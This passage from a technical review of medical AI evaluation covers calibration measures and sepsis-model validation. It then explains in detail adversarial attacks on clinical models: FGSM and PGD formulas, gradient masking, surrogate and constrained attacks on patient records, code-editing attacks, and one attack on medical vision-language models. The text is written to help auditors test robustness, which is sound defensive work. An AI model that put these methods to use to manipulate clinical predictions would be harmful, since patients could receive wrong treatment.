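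Seventeen measures met both criteria, fourteen met one, and the F1 score met neither. Classification accuracy is one of the measures that are not proper at most thresholds. Recalibrating ADNEX improved its probabilities, but its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from 0.79 to 0.69 because accuracy gives a needless operation the same weight as a missed cancer.

ECE is one of the seventeen and is rated "Not inadvisable, but not essential either" because it summarizes the calibration plot but conceals the nature and direction of the miscalibration. The O:E ratio, intercept and slope receive the same rating because each covers only part of calibration.

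The assessment arguably overrates ECE by classing it as strictly proper. Only the correct probabilities can achieve the best expected value of a strictly proper measure, but a model that gives every patient the average risk also has an ECE of zero, apart from chance. None of the eleven models in the simulations did this.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting four things:

- the AUROC
- a calibration plot, preferably smoothed
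- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with decision curve analysis
- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the event

*The Lancet Digital Health* published the guidance in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models to support medical decisions*, with the same number of measures and the same four recommendations.

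According to the preprint, calibration is less important in internal validation, where the O:E ratio should be close to 1. Eniolade's audit was internal, so it measured ECE where calibration is least likely to fail.

### Calibration in other hospitals

In 2018, Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released its first model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that several external validations then found that the model's discrimination and calibration were poor.

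*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for the first model, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported from three sites. Epic responded, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the reviewed studies mostly covered its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital.

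Wong and colleagues tested the current version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. The AUROC was much better, between 0.82 and 0.92. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system had to set its alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital therefore cannot safely copy another hospital's threshold. Some of the variation probably comes from differences between the patients, and these figures do not measure calibration directly.

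Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the version without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalizations in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), a later preprint from Tufts Medical Center. They point out that the score is not an absolute probability. An auditor would therefore have to convert the scores into risks before calculating a meaningful ECE.

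The model updates its score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the Tufts scores hour by hour, only about 4% of those at 25 or above preceded sepsis within the next eight hours. A doctor who took 25 to mean a 25% risk over that period would overestimate it at least sixfold. The usual method, which takes each patient's highest score, gave 14.5% instead of 4%, and an AUROC of 0.86 instead of 0.62.

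The share of alerts that are correct may also vary with age. Among patients flagged based on their highest score, 22.9% of those under 34 had sepsis, compared with 13.7% of those over 69. The figure for younger patients is based on only about 19 true alerts, so the difference could be partly due to chance. Results were similar for men and women and across racial groups.

A deployed model can harm patients and still look well calibrated, because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model predicts that some intensive-care patients will almost certainly die, and their doctors withdraw treatment as a result. The patients die and the model looks well calibrated, even if some of them could have survived. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues call such cases harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, and argue that researchers should judge a model by its effect on treatment decisions and patient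 outcomes.

### Errors in groups nobody thought to check

Subgroup plots work only if the analyst knows which subgroups to examine. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) proposes a way to search for them. The method calculates an error for each case by subtracting the predicted probability from the outcome (1 or 0). A neural network then learns to place cases with similar errors close together, and the method averages the errors of neighbouring cases. A positive average means the prediction model underestimates risk in that region, and a negative average means it overestimates risk.

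The first test of the method used 10,000 artificial cases in three clusters. The model's log-odds were correct in one cluster, too high by 1 in another and too low by 1 in the third, so a predicted risk of 12% corresponded to a true risk of 12%, about 5% or about 27%, respectively. The overall calibration plot looked nearly perfect because the errors cancelled out. The method was not given the clusters, but its error estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors on held-out cases.

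Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested twelve large language models on four benchmarks and found that calibration often varied with the type of input, though some models were miscalibrated in much the same way across all types. They did not test clinical models, so it is still unclear how common such hidden regions are in patient data.

A flexible search can also find regions that are only noise. At the extreme, the network could isolate every case and treat its outcome as a pattern. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar discourage this by penalizing neighbourhoods that contain too few cases, and they estimate the errors of test cases only from training cases. An auditor can add a permutation check by repeatedly shuffling the errors among the patients, rerunning the search each time, and seeing whether the real data produce a stronger pattern than the shuffled data. With a test set as small as the 114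 breast samples in Eniolade's audit, this check would probably miss a real fault in the model.

### The case for ECE

ECE is popular for practical reasons. A program can calculate it for hundreds of models without anyone inspecting a plot. An auditor can set an alarm for when it rises or use it to rank models, though the ranking is fair only if the models are tested on the same patients. ECE also needs no decision threshold, which is useful when clinicians disagree about the threshold, as they did for ADNEX, or when a developer does not yet know how hospitals will use the model.

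ECE also detects severe miscalibration. Dividing all of ADNEX's predicted risks by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged but raise its ECE from 0.091 to about 0.48.

Net benefit misses errors that ECE counts. Model B had the same net benefit as a perfectly calibrated model, even though it predicted a 52% risk for 250 patients and 60% of them had the event. Those patients would still get the right treatment, but they would be told their risk was lower than it was, which could matter to someone deciding whether to have a risky operation.

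An auditor can report all of these measures together. ECE requires a predicted risk and an outcome for each patient, and the same two columns are enough to calculate the O:E ratio, intercept and slope and to draw a calibration plot. The only additional input for net benefit is a threshold, and subgroup plots need only the characteristic that defines the subgroup.

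## How the fast gradient sign method tests a model

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) tests a model on altered data, unlike the calibration measures above. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014 for image classifiers, and Eniolade calls it the most widely used adversarial test in the literature.

### Where the formula comes from

FGSM uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model is about one patient. For a model with two outcomes, the loss is usually −ln(p) if the patient had the event and −ln(1 − p) if not, where p is the predicted risk. For a patient who had the event, a predicted risk of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, and a risk of 12% gives a loss of 2.12.

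Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε, the perturbation budget, and wants to raise the loss as far as possible. There are too many combinations of changes to try them all, so FGSM treats the loss as a straight-line function of the inputs near the patient's real values x. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss for input i, and δᵢ is the change to that input, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ.

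Each term in the sum involves only one input, so the attacker can maximize the terms one at a time. Where the slope is positive, the best change is the largest allowed increase, +ε. Where it is negative, the best change is the largest allowed decrease, −ε. In both cases the change is ε times the sign of the slope, which gives the formula

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L).

The gradient ∇L is the list of all the slopes. The formula uses only their signs, so an input that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it strongly.

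### The attack on a logistic regression

For a logistic regression, whose score z is the log-odds of the predicted risk, the slope of the loss for input i is (p − y)wᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight and y is 1 for a patient with the event and 0 for one without. Since p is always between 0 and 1, the factor p − y is negative for every patient with the event and positive for every patient without it. FGSM therefore lowers the log-odds of patients with the event and raises the log-odds of the others, in each case by

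ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is shorthand for the sum of the absolute weights.

In this example, the invented woman with a 12% predicted risk of malignancy does have cancer. Her model has three standardized inputs with weights of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5, and the auditor sets ε to 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation. FGSM lowers the first and third inputs by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. These changes reduce her log-odds by 0.12, 0.05 and 0.08, for a total drop of 0.25, from −1.99 to −2.24. Her predicted risk falls from 12% to 9.6%, below the 10% threshold for the advanced operation.

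The straight-line approximation gives a rise of 0.220 in her loss, and the actual rise is 0.223. The shift in the score is exact because the score is linear, and no other changes within the budget could move it further. FGSM is therefore the strongest possible attack on logistic regression at a given ε, but it only approximates the strongest attack on a neural network.

At this budget, the attack can lower the predicted risk of a patient who had the event to below the 10% threshold if it was originally between 10% and 12.5%. For a patient who did not have the event, it can raise the predicted risk above the threshold if it was originally between 8% and 10%. All other patients stay on the same side of the threshold.

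With only three inputs, random errors shift the score nearly as much as the attack does. If each input moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the score would typically shift by about 0.15. But when the weights are similar in size, the attack's advantage over random noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so an attack can shift a linear score nearly 390 times as far as random noise of the same size. This is why alterations too faint to see can change a model's classification of an image.

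### Measuring the damage

Researchers measure the effect of an attack in several ways, and the results for the same attack can differ widely depending on the measure. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses two of the most common measures, the model's accuracy on the attacked images and the fooling ratio, which is the share of images whose predicted class changes.

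Suppose a model classifies 85 of 100 patients correctly, and an attack turns 25 of those correct predictions into errors. The accuracy under attack is 60% and the fooling ratio is 25%. The attack success rate is 29% if it is defined as the share of the 85 correct predictions that the attack changed to errors, or 40% if it is defined as the share of all patients misclassified after the attack. The 40% figure includes 15 errors that the model made before the attack.

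Accuracy also depends on a cut-off, which is effectively 50% in most studies with two outcomes. At that cut-off, the woman with a 12% risk already counts as an error, so the attack cannot lower accuracy by changing her prediction, even though it changes her operation. An auditor of a clinical model should count the decisions that change at the hospital's threshold.

Another measure is the smallest ε that changes the decision for a patient. For a logistic regression, this is the distance from her log-odds to the threshold's log-odds, divided by ‖w‖₁. In the example it is 0.205 / 2.5, or 0.082. For other models, the auditor has to search for it by attacking with increasing values of ε, and a better attack might find a smaller one.

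A curve of performance against ε is more informative than a result at any single budget because it shows where the model starts to fail. An average over several budgets hides that point. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), which compares small image models, averages its results over budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, which are changes of one to eight levels on the usual 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness. A model that collapses at two levels could get the same average as one that declines steadily.

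### Why the AUROC can fall to zero

An attacked model can have an AUROC far below 0.5, the value expected from random guessing. FGSM uses each patient's true outcome, so it lowers the scores of patients with the event and raises the scores of those without it. If the allowed change to the inputs is large enough, patients with the event tend to score lower than those without it.

For a linear model the effect has an exact formula. Take a random pair, one patient with the event and one without, whose scores are z₁ and z₀. The attack lowers z₁ by ε‖w‖₁ and raises z₀ by the same amount, so it narrows the gap by 2ε‖w‖₁. The pair stays in the right order only if the original gap was larger than that:

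AUROC under attack = P(z₁ − z₀ > 2ε‖w‖₁).

If the gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the weights are those in the example above, the AUROC falls as follows.

| ε | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Complete reversals happen in real models too. *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks on models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In one setting, the average AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.00.

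Only someone who knows every patient's outcome can produce a reversal like this. An auditor knows the outcomes from the test records, but nobody altering the record of a newly admitted patient knows whether that patient will die. A fraudulent biller also has no reason to raise some patients' predicted risks and lower others'. If the biller raised every patient's log-odds by 0.25, the AUROC would stay at 0.91, even though everyone with a risk between 8% and 10% would become eligible for the procedure. The loss of AUROC measures the worst case over the whole test set, and it can miss an attack that matters to an insurer.

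### Why passing FGSM proves little

If FGSM changes a prediction, the altered record is enough to show that a change within the perturbation budget can make the model wrong. If FGSM fails, another change within the same budget may still do so.

FGSM can miss a vulnerable point partly because it takes a single step. In a neural network, the slope of the loss changes along the way, so a direction that raises the loss at first may lower it later. Suppose that raising a blood value by 0.05 would change a prediction, but raising it by 0.1 would change it back. With ε set to 0.1, FGSM tests only the 0.1 increase and doesn't find the change at 0.05.

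The gradient can also be missing or useless, a problem called gradient masking. Suppose a developer multiplies all of a network's scores by 100. The patients' ranking and every decision at a 50% threshold stay the same, so the same perturbations still overturn those decisions. But a score of 3 becomes 300, and single-precision arithmetic rounds the resulting probability to exactly 1. If the patient had the event, p − y is exactly 0, so every slope is 0, FGSM changes nothing, and the model wrongly appears robust. Tree models have flat gradients by design, so auditors have to attack them in other ways.

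Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the single step. It moves the inputs a short distance α, calculates the gradient again at the new point, and repeats. After each step it clips any input that has strayed more than ε from its real value:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = clip(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇L(x⁽ᵗ⁾))).

PGD still depends on gradients, so gradient masking can also make it fail. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks with different weaknesses. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, each with a different loss. The third searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between classes. The last, Square Attack, tries random square patches and uses only the model's outputs, so it works even when the gradient is near zero. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail.

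A skin cancer benchmark shows how much the choice of attack matters. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025) trained five types of network to tell benign from malignant skin lesions and tested them on 660 images. They set ε to 4/255 and ran PGD for 20 steps. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Two AutoAttack components |
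|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 88.9 | 65.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| DenseNet121 | 89.6 | 47.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0 | 56.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.7 | 61.7 | 15.2 | 12.7 |

ResNet50 was the most robust of the five networks when tested with FGSM alone, but under PGD it classified only six of the 660 images correctly. Although each network was trained only once, the drop from FGSM to PGD is far too large to be chance.

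The benchmark's last test is called AutoAttack, but it includes only two of AutoAttack's four components. One of the missing components uses a loss that requires at least three classes, so the full AutoAttack does not work unmodified on models with two outcomes, which include most clinical prediction models.

In the same benchmark, three of the five networks did better under FGSM than on unaltered images after adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. ResNet50 rose from 60% on unaltered images to 83% under FGSM. These results are suspicious because an attack designed to cause errors should not correct so many of them. ResNet50's AUROC on unaltered images was 0.45, worse than guessing, so the training or the test on those images may have been faulty.

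### Recent experiments on medical images

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the full AutoAttack on models for five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardized medical image datasets. The images were 32 × 32 pixels and the perturbation budget was again 4/255. Under attack, ordinary models had an accuracy of at most 0.04%, while adversarially trained models kept between 57% and 74%.

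They also investigated why ordinary models are so fragile. They altered each training image with PGD until a model classified it as a different, randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. To a radiologist, the new training set would look like the old one with the wrong labels. But they trained a new model on it and tested that model on unaltered images with the correct labels. It reached 59% accuracy on nine types of tissue, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%.

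The new model could have learned only from the faint patterns that the attack had added, so these patterns carry information about disease. An ordinary model uses them because they improve its predictions. The vulnerability is hard to remove because a model that ignores the patterns loses some accuracy on ordinary images.

The much larger experiment in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) is less informative than it looks. It tested seven networks on four medical datasets with seven attacks and five budgets, for 3,500 combinations of settings, but the networks had been trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and not on the medical tasks. In the white-box tests, FGSM succeeded 91.5% of the time and the repeated-step attacks at least 97.7%. These rates count every wrong answer after an attack as a success, and a network that guesses among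 five, seven or nine classes is wrong 80% to 89% of the time without an attack. Most of the attacks through a surrogate had success rates of about 81%, which is within that range.

The same flaw may explain the paper's main finding, that the attack's success hardly depends on how much it distorts the image. The size of the distortion makes little difference if the model is wrong even without the attack.

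Newer types of model are vulnerable too. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) tests vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. Models fine-tuned on medical images did well on unaltered images, but PGD cut their accuracy to about 25%. Versions that reason step by step before answering were more robust to the attack than versions that answer directly. The reasoning may help, but the attack on these versions may simply have been weaker, because the gradient is harder to compute through a long generated text.

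Small budgets can make a model misclassify most images. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites experiments in which a budget of 0.004 cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is a change of about one brightness level.

### Heart signals and brain networks

On an electrocardiogram (ECG), FGSM moves every point of the trace up or down by the same amount, which can leave a jagged line that a cardiologist might notice. Smooth adversarial perturbations avoid this by imitating the shapes of a natural heartbeat. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, used them to test a defence that trains a model to rely on the main waves of the heartbeat and ignore other variation. Under attack, the model trained this way still made many errors, but its F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of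 alarms that are correct) was 0.632, compared with 0.541 for a defence that smooths the signal.

Srinivasan, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Neural Network Learning on the Pediatric Structural Connectome*, used FGSM with budgets from 0.00001 to 0.001 to attack three models that predict a person's sex from a map of the connections between 379 brain regions. The most accurate model on unaltered data, a graph network with shortcut connections between its layers, classified 83% of the children correctly. Its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing, at budgets of 0.0005 and above. A simpler graph network had an accuracy of 79% on unaltered data and was the most robust of the three.

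Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the better model was fragile partly because it was more complex. They also suggest that it had learned noise in its training data, and this explanation fits the results better. Size alone cannot be the reason, since the third model, a standard neural network, had about 15 times as many parameters and resisted the attack better.

The budget of 0.0005 is not comparable with the 4/255 (about 0.016) in the image studies, because a budget is meaningful only relative to the scale of the inputs, and brain-network features and pixels have different scales.

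### When the surrogate differs from the target

Bortsova and colleagues studied attacks through surrogates, using 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 images of lymph node tissue. They trained surrogates that differed from the target in design, training data or both. They set the budget at 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 1% of the range, because the changes were still hard to see. The table gives the target's AUROC, averaged over FGSM and PGD.

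| Surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, different data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different design, different data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The "different data" came from the same source as the target's data but from other patients, and that difference was enough to weaken the attack considerably. An auditor who used only a surrogate of a different design would have concluded that the lymph node model was fairly robust.

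The models in the table started from random weights. Many developers instead start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which made the retinal models more accurate but far easier to attack. The fall in AUROC from 0.94 to 0.00 occurred when the target and surrogate had the same design and were both pretrained. When both were pretrained but had different designs, the AUROC still fell to 0.24. When only the target was pretrained, a surrogate of the same design reduced it only to 0.80. Pretraining both models on ImageNet probably gives them similar boundaries between the classes. The lymph node models did not benefit from pretraining, and attacks on them were less effective when both the target and surrogate were pretrained.

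FGSM was sometimes the stronger attack in these tests. On the retinal images it cut the AUROC to 0.44, compared with 0.56 for PGD at the same budget. PGD probably fits its changes too closely to the surrogate, so some of them do not work on the target. An auditor who has to use a surrogate should therefore run both.

As a control that any auditor can copy, Bortsova and colleagues also shuffled each perturbation at random across the pixels, which kept the sizes of the changes but destroyed the pattern. The shuffled noise left the retinal AUROC at 0.85, so nearly all of the damage came from the pattern.

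### Lessons from chest X-ray studies

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies published between 2018 and 2021. Every study used a single chest X-ray dataset, and nine tested only one network design. Nine reduced the task to two classes, such as healthy or diseased, although one X-ray can show several diseases. Only five considered an attacker without full access to the model. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks but ran them with few steps and small budgets.

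In their own experiments, they attacked models of the same design, each trained on a different X-ray collection, using PGD with 25 steps and a budget of 1/255. When they checked only the most probable disease, the model trained on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection was the most robust, at 13.8%. When they compared the three most probable diseases, a model trained on a Spanish collection was the most robust, at 34.9%, compared with 21.4% for the NIH model. A researcher using only one dataset and one measure could therefore have judged either model the safer choice.

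Some of these results also suggest that the attack was too weak. As the budget grew, accuracy for the most probable disease rose from 3.8% to 8.1%. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a thorough attack can never do worse with the larger budget. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space.

Their tables contain a second warning sign. For the model trained on the combined collections, a direct white-box attack left 4.8% accuracy, while attacks through surrogate models left only 2.3% to 2.5%. An attacker with full access could have used the same altered images, so the direct attack missed more damaging changes that were available to it.

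A sound evaluation gives readers enough detail to make these checks. It describes what the attacker knows and can alter, and states ε, the scale of the inputs, and the number and size of the steps. It reports performance on unaltered data and a curve of performance over several budgets. It includes at least one repeated-step attack and one that needs no gradient, and if it uses a surrogate, it explains how the surrogate differs from the target. Eniolade uses FGSM as the main gradient test in the audit, but acknowledges that PGD is substantially stronger. A large drop in AUROC in that audit is therefore good evidence of a weakness, but a small drop is only weak evidence of robustness for any model more complex than a logistic regression.

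## Attacking models of patient records

FGSM suits images because every pixel has the same scale, and making any pixel slightly lighter or darker still leaves a valid picture. The fields in a patient record, however, have different units, some fields depend on others, and a diagnosis code is either present or absent, so it can't change slightly. An auditor who runs FGSM on records without allowing for these differences may test impossible changes and miss some that could happen.

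### One budget for features on different scales

In the breast cancer dataset, the range of mean area is more than 20,000 times as wide as that of mean smoothness. If an auditor attacks the raw values with ε set to 0.15, the attack could move the lowest mean smoothness in the dataset above the highest, since the range is only 0.11 wide, or push a typical value below zero. For mean area, 0.15 is about 0.006% of the range. The audit would effectively test the model's response to impossible smoothness values while barely changing area.

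Rescaling the features fixes this mismatch. If the auditor expresses every feature as a share of its range, an ε of 0.01 allows a change of 0.0011 in mean smoothness and 23.6 in mean area. More commonly, auditors measure ε in standard deviations. If heart rate has a standard deviation of 18 beats per minute, an ε of 0.1 allows a change of 1.8 beats per minute.

A few recording errors can distort an attack budget measured in standard deviations. Suppose 1,000 temperatures have a standard deviation of 0.7 °C, but someone enters one of them as 370 instead of 37.0. The standard deviation rises to about 10.5 °C. An ε of 0.1 now allows a change of about 1 °C instead of 0.07 °C, which is enough to turn a normal reading into a fever. This could easily happen with MIMIC-IV, whose compilers left implausible values in the data. An auditor should therefore remove such values before standardizing, and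 also report each budget in clinical units.

A standard deviation describes how much patients differ from one another, not how accurately a nurse can measure a patient. The auditor can instead base ε on measurement error. In *Privacy-Aware Early Detection of COVID-19 Through Adversarial Training*, Rohanian, Kouchaki and colleagues (2022) explain FGSM by noting that every measurement has limited precision, so a classifier should treat two records alike if they differ by less than that precision. Their models predicted COVID-19 test results from blood tests and vital signs, but they used FGSM to protect patients' privacy. They added the noise to a hidden layer of the network during training, so their ε does not correspond to any number of degrees or beats per minute.

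To apply the idea to the inputs, an auditor needs a separate budget for each feature. Suppose blood pressure readings are accurate to within 5 mmHg, heart rates to within 2 beats and temperatures to within 0.2 °C. With standard deviations of 20 mmHg, 18 beats and 0.7 °C, the budgets are 0.25, 0.11 and 0.29 standard deviations. The most that an attack can shift a logistic regression's log-odds is then

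Σᵢ εᵢ|wᵢ|

instead of ε‖w‖₁. If this shift changes a patient's treatment, two acceptable sets of measurements of the same patient could lead to opposite decisions.

This is still a worst case. If a model uses six vital signs, and their errors are independent and equally likely to go up or down, all six errors push the risk in the harmful direction only one time in 64. The errors will also rarely all be as large as the budget allows.

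Small budgets also keep the test meaningful, because an adversarial test assumes that the correct answer stays the same when the input changes. Faint noise on a photograph of a tumour doesn't change the correct answer, but a patient whose systolic blood pressure really falls from 120 to 80 is in more danger, so the predicted risk should rise.

### Changes that a record allows

Even a reasonable perturbation budget can produce a patient record that could not exist. Suppose a dataset codes men as 1 and women as 0, and 56% of the patients are men. The standard deviation of sex is then about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 standard deviations can change a man's code from 1 to 0.95. No hospital would record that value, but a logistic regression will still calculate a risk from it.

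The same budget rules out changes that could happen. If 1% of patients have a certain diagnosis, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so adding the diagnosis to a record is a change of ten standard deviations. A fraudulent biller could make that change with one entry, but a budget of 0.1 excludes it.

Other impossible records come from changing related fields separately. Systolic blood pressure must be higher than diastolic. With an ε of half a standard deviation, FGSM might lower a patient's systolic pressure by 10 mmHg and raise the diastolic by 7.5, turning a reading of 100/85 into 90/92.5. In the breast cancer data, the average of a feature's three largest values cannot be lower than the mean of all its values, but FGSM can lower that average and raise the mean.

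*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a review of security research on healthcare AI, points out that a patient's sex and height should stay the same during an intensive-care stay, while blood pressure can vary. Which fields can be altered also depends on who the attacker is. Patients can misreport their own information, especially in telemedicine, and might do so to hide a stigmatized condition or move up a waiting list for surgery, but they usually cannot alter measurements that the hospital takes. An auditor can represent each attacker by freezing the fields that the attacker cannot change.

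A constrained attack builds these rules into the search for a harmful change. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, use a version of PGD that subtracts a penalty from the loss for every broken rule:

loss − Σ penalty(x, rule).

For the blood pressure rule, the penalty could be how far diastolic pressure exceeds systolic pressure, which is 2.5 for the reading of 90/92.5. The attack then gains less by moving towards impossible records. After each step, a repair operation moves the record back to the nearest values that obey the rules.

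### Scoring attacks by plausibility

AURORA, an open-source tool that Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, also corrects invalid values, and gives less weight to attacks that change a record too much. It measures the distance between the original and altered records, adding 2 for each category that changes and a scaled distance for the numerical features. It compares this with a threshold of

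2C + Σⱼ |median(Xⱼ)|,

where C is the number of categorical features and the sum covers the numerical ones. Attacks up to the threshold count in full. Beyond it their weight falls steadily, reaching 0.1 at twice the threshold, and then keeps shrinking.

The only case study uses network traffic rather than patient records. Silva and colleagues used 1,000 samples to attack a boosted-tree model that detects intrusions from two numerical and two categorical features. HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's decisions, changed 81.8% of the predictions when it ignored the rules of the data, but it put values as high as 247,739 in fields that should contain only 0 or 1. Because the median distance was 147, well above the threshold of about 4, AURORA reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%. When Silva and colleagues made the altered records obey the rules, the attack changed 42.9% of the predictions,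 and AURORA did not reduce this figure.

A valid record can still be implausible. The threshold includes 2 for every categorical feature, so an attack can change all of them at once without a penalty. The valid HopSkipJump attack had a median distance of 4.0, which is what changing both categories would produce. In patient records, the same rule would let an attack change someone's sex and type of admission together. A hospital would need to add its own limits on which categories can change.

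Badly chosen attacks can also raise the final score. AURORA rates a model's robustness from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning greater robustness. With the attacks that broke the rules, the intrusion model scored 83 on average over all attacks and 73 in the worst case. With the valid attacks, it scored 65 and 13. The scores were higher with the invalid attacks because AURORA almost ignores them, not because the model resisted them. Silva and colleagues warn that testers who use unsuitable attacks could wrongly judge a model robust.

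### Attacks on diagnosis and drug codes

Many patient histories consist mainly of codes, so an attack must add, remove or replace whole codes. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) attacked models that predict how long a patient will go before developing acute kidney injury. The data cover 77,809 hospital patients, with an average of 66 codes each across five visits. About 16% developed the injury while under observation.

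The attack needs only the model's outputs. For each code in a patient's history, it measures how much the predicted time changes when the code is removed. It also tries adding related codes, which must belong to the same group in a medical classification and occur in at least 75% of the records that contain the original code. The second condition prevents some contradictions, such as a record with both type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which are neighbours in the classification but almost never appear together.

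The attack scores each possible edit by multiplying its effect on the prediction by e^(λs), where s measures how similar the edited history is to the original and λ sets how much similarity counts. A neural network trained on medical histories computes s. The attack makes the highest-scoring edits first, and wherever it would remove a code, it also tries replacing it. It stops when it reaches the desired prediction or s drops below 0.90.

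Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues attacked four models on 3,549 patients and assessed the damage with the C-index, which is like the AUROC but measures how well a model ranks patients by the time until an event. The attacks lowered the C-index from 0.62–0.71 to 0.06–0.08. Random edits left it at 0.52–0.64, so the choice of edits caused most of the drop.

As with an AUROC near zero, such a complete reversal is possible only for someone who knows the true outcomes. The attack shortened the predicted times of patients with no observed injury and lengthened those of patients who had one. When the test included only patients with an observed injury, the C-index fell much less, from between 0.52 and 0.56 to between 0.39 and 0.48. (For two models, the results table appears to list its columns in a different order from its headings. The figures here use the order that agrees with the paper's text.)

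Some of the edits are also less subtle than the similarity limit suggests. The most commonly added diagnosis was a heart attack, in 12.4% of cases. A doctor would probably notice an unexplained heart attack in a patient's history, even if a neural network rated the new history at least 90% similar to the old one. The test shows that the models depend heavily on a few codes, but clinicians would have to review the altered histories to judge whether the changes would go unnoticed.

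### Models without gradients

Many models of patient records are random forests or boosted trees. Their output is piecewise constant, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM cannot use it. Auditors therefore compute the attack on a surrogate, such as a logistic regression, and apply it to the original model. The attack may fail because the surrogate's gradients point in the wrong directions, even if the original model is vulnerable.

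A surrogate can lead an attack to change a variable in the wrong direction. Suppose a forest has learned that systolic pressures below 90 and above 180 are both dangerous. Its surrogate, a logistic regression, can only learn that risk steadily rises or falls with pressure, and suppose it has learned that risk falls. The attack tries to lower the predicted risk for a patient with a pressure of 182 who later died, so it raises the pressure to 185. The forest still predicts a high risk, and the patient is counted as evidence of robustness, even though lowering the pressure to 179 would have changed the prediction.

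Djilani and colleagues directly compare surrogate attacks with attacks on the trees. One of their datasets, WIDS, concerns the survival of intensive-care patients and has 186 features and 31 rules that altered records must obey. They attacked only the records of patients with the positive outcome, presumably death, and measured recall, the share of these patients that a model still identified.

Their strongest attack starts with the constrained version of PGD, then switches to a search that needs only the model's outputs. The search keeps a set of altered records and repeatedly combines and modifies the best ones. It favours records that mislead the model, differ little from the original and obey the rules. Only the search works for trees.

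The table shows recall on WIDS, in per cent. The second column gives the recall of the model used to build the attack, before and after the attack. STG, RLN and TabNet are neural networks for tabular data, and TabICL is a tabular foundation model.

| Attack built on | Effect on that model | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 49.3 | 80.4 |
| STG | 77.6 → 63.6 | 47.2 | 73.2 |
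| RLN | 77.5 → 60.9 | 46.9 | 70.7 |
| TabNet | 79.7 → 5.5 | 11.9 | 67.4 |
| TabICL | 75.5 → 30.5 | 27.7 | 56.7 |
| The target itself | – | 11.0 | 35.7 |

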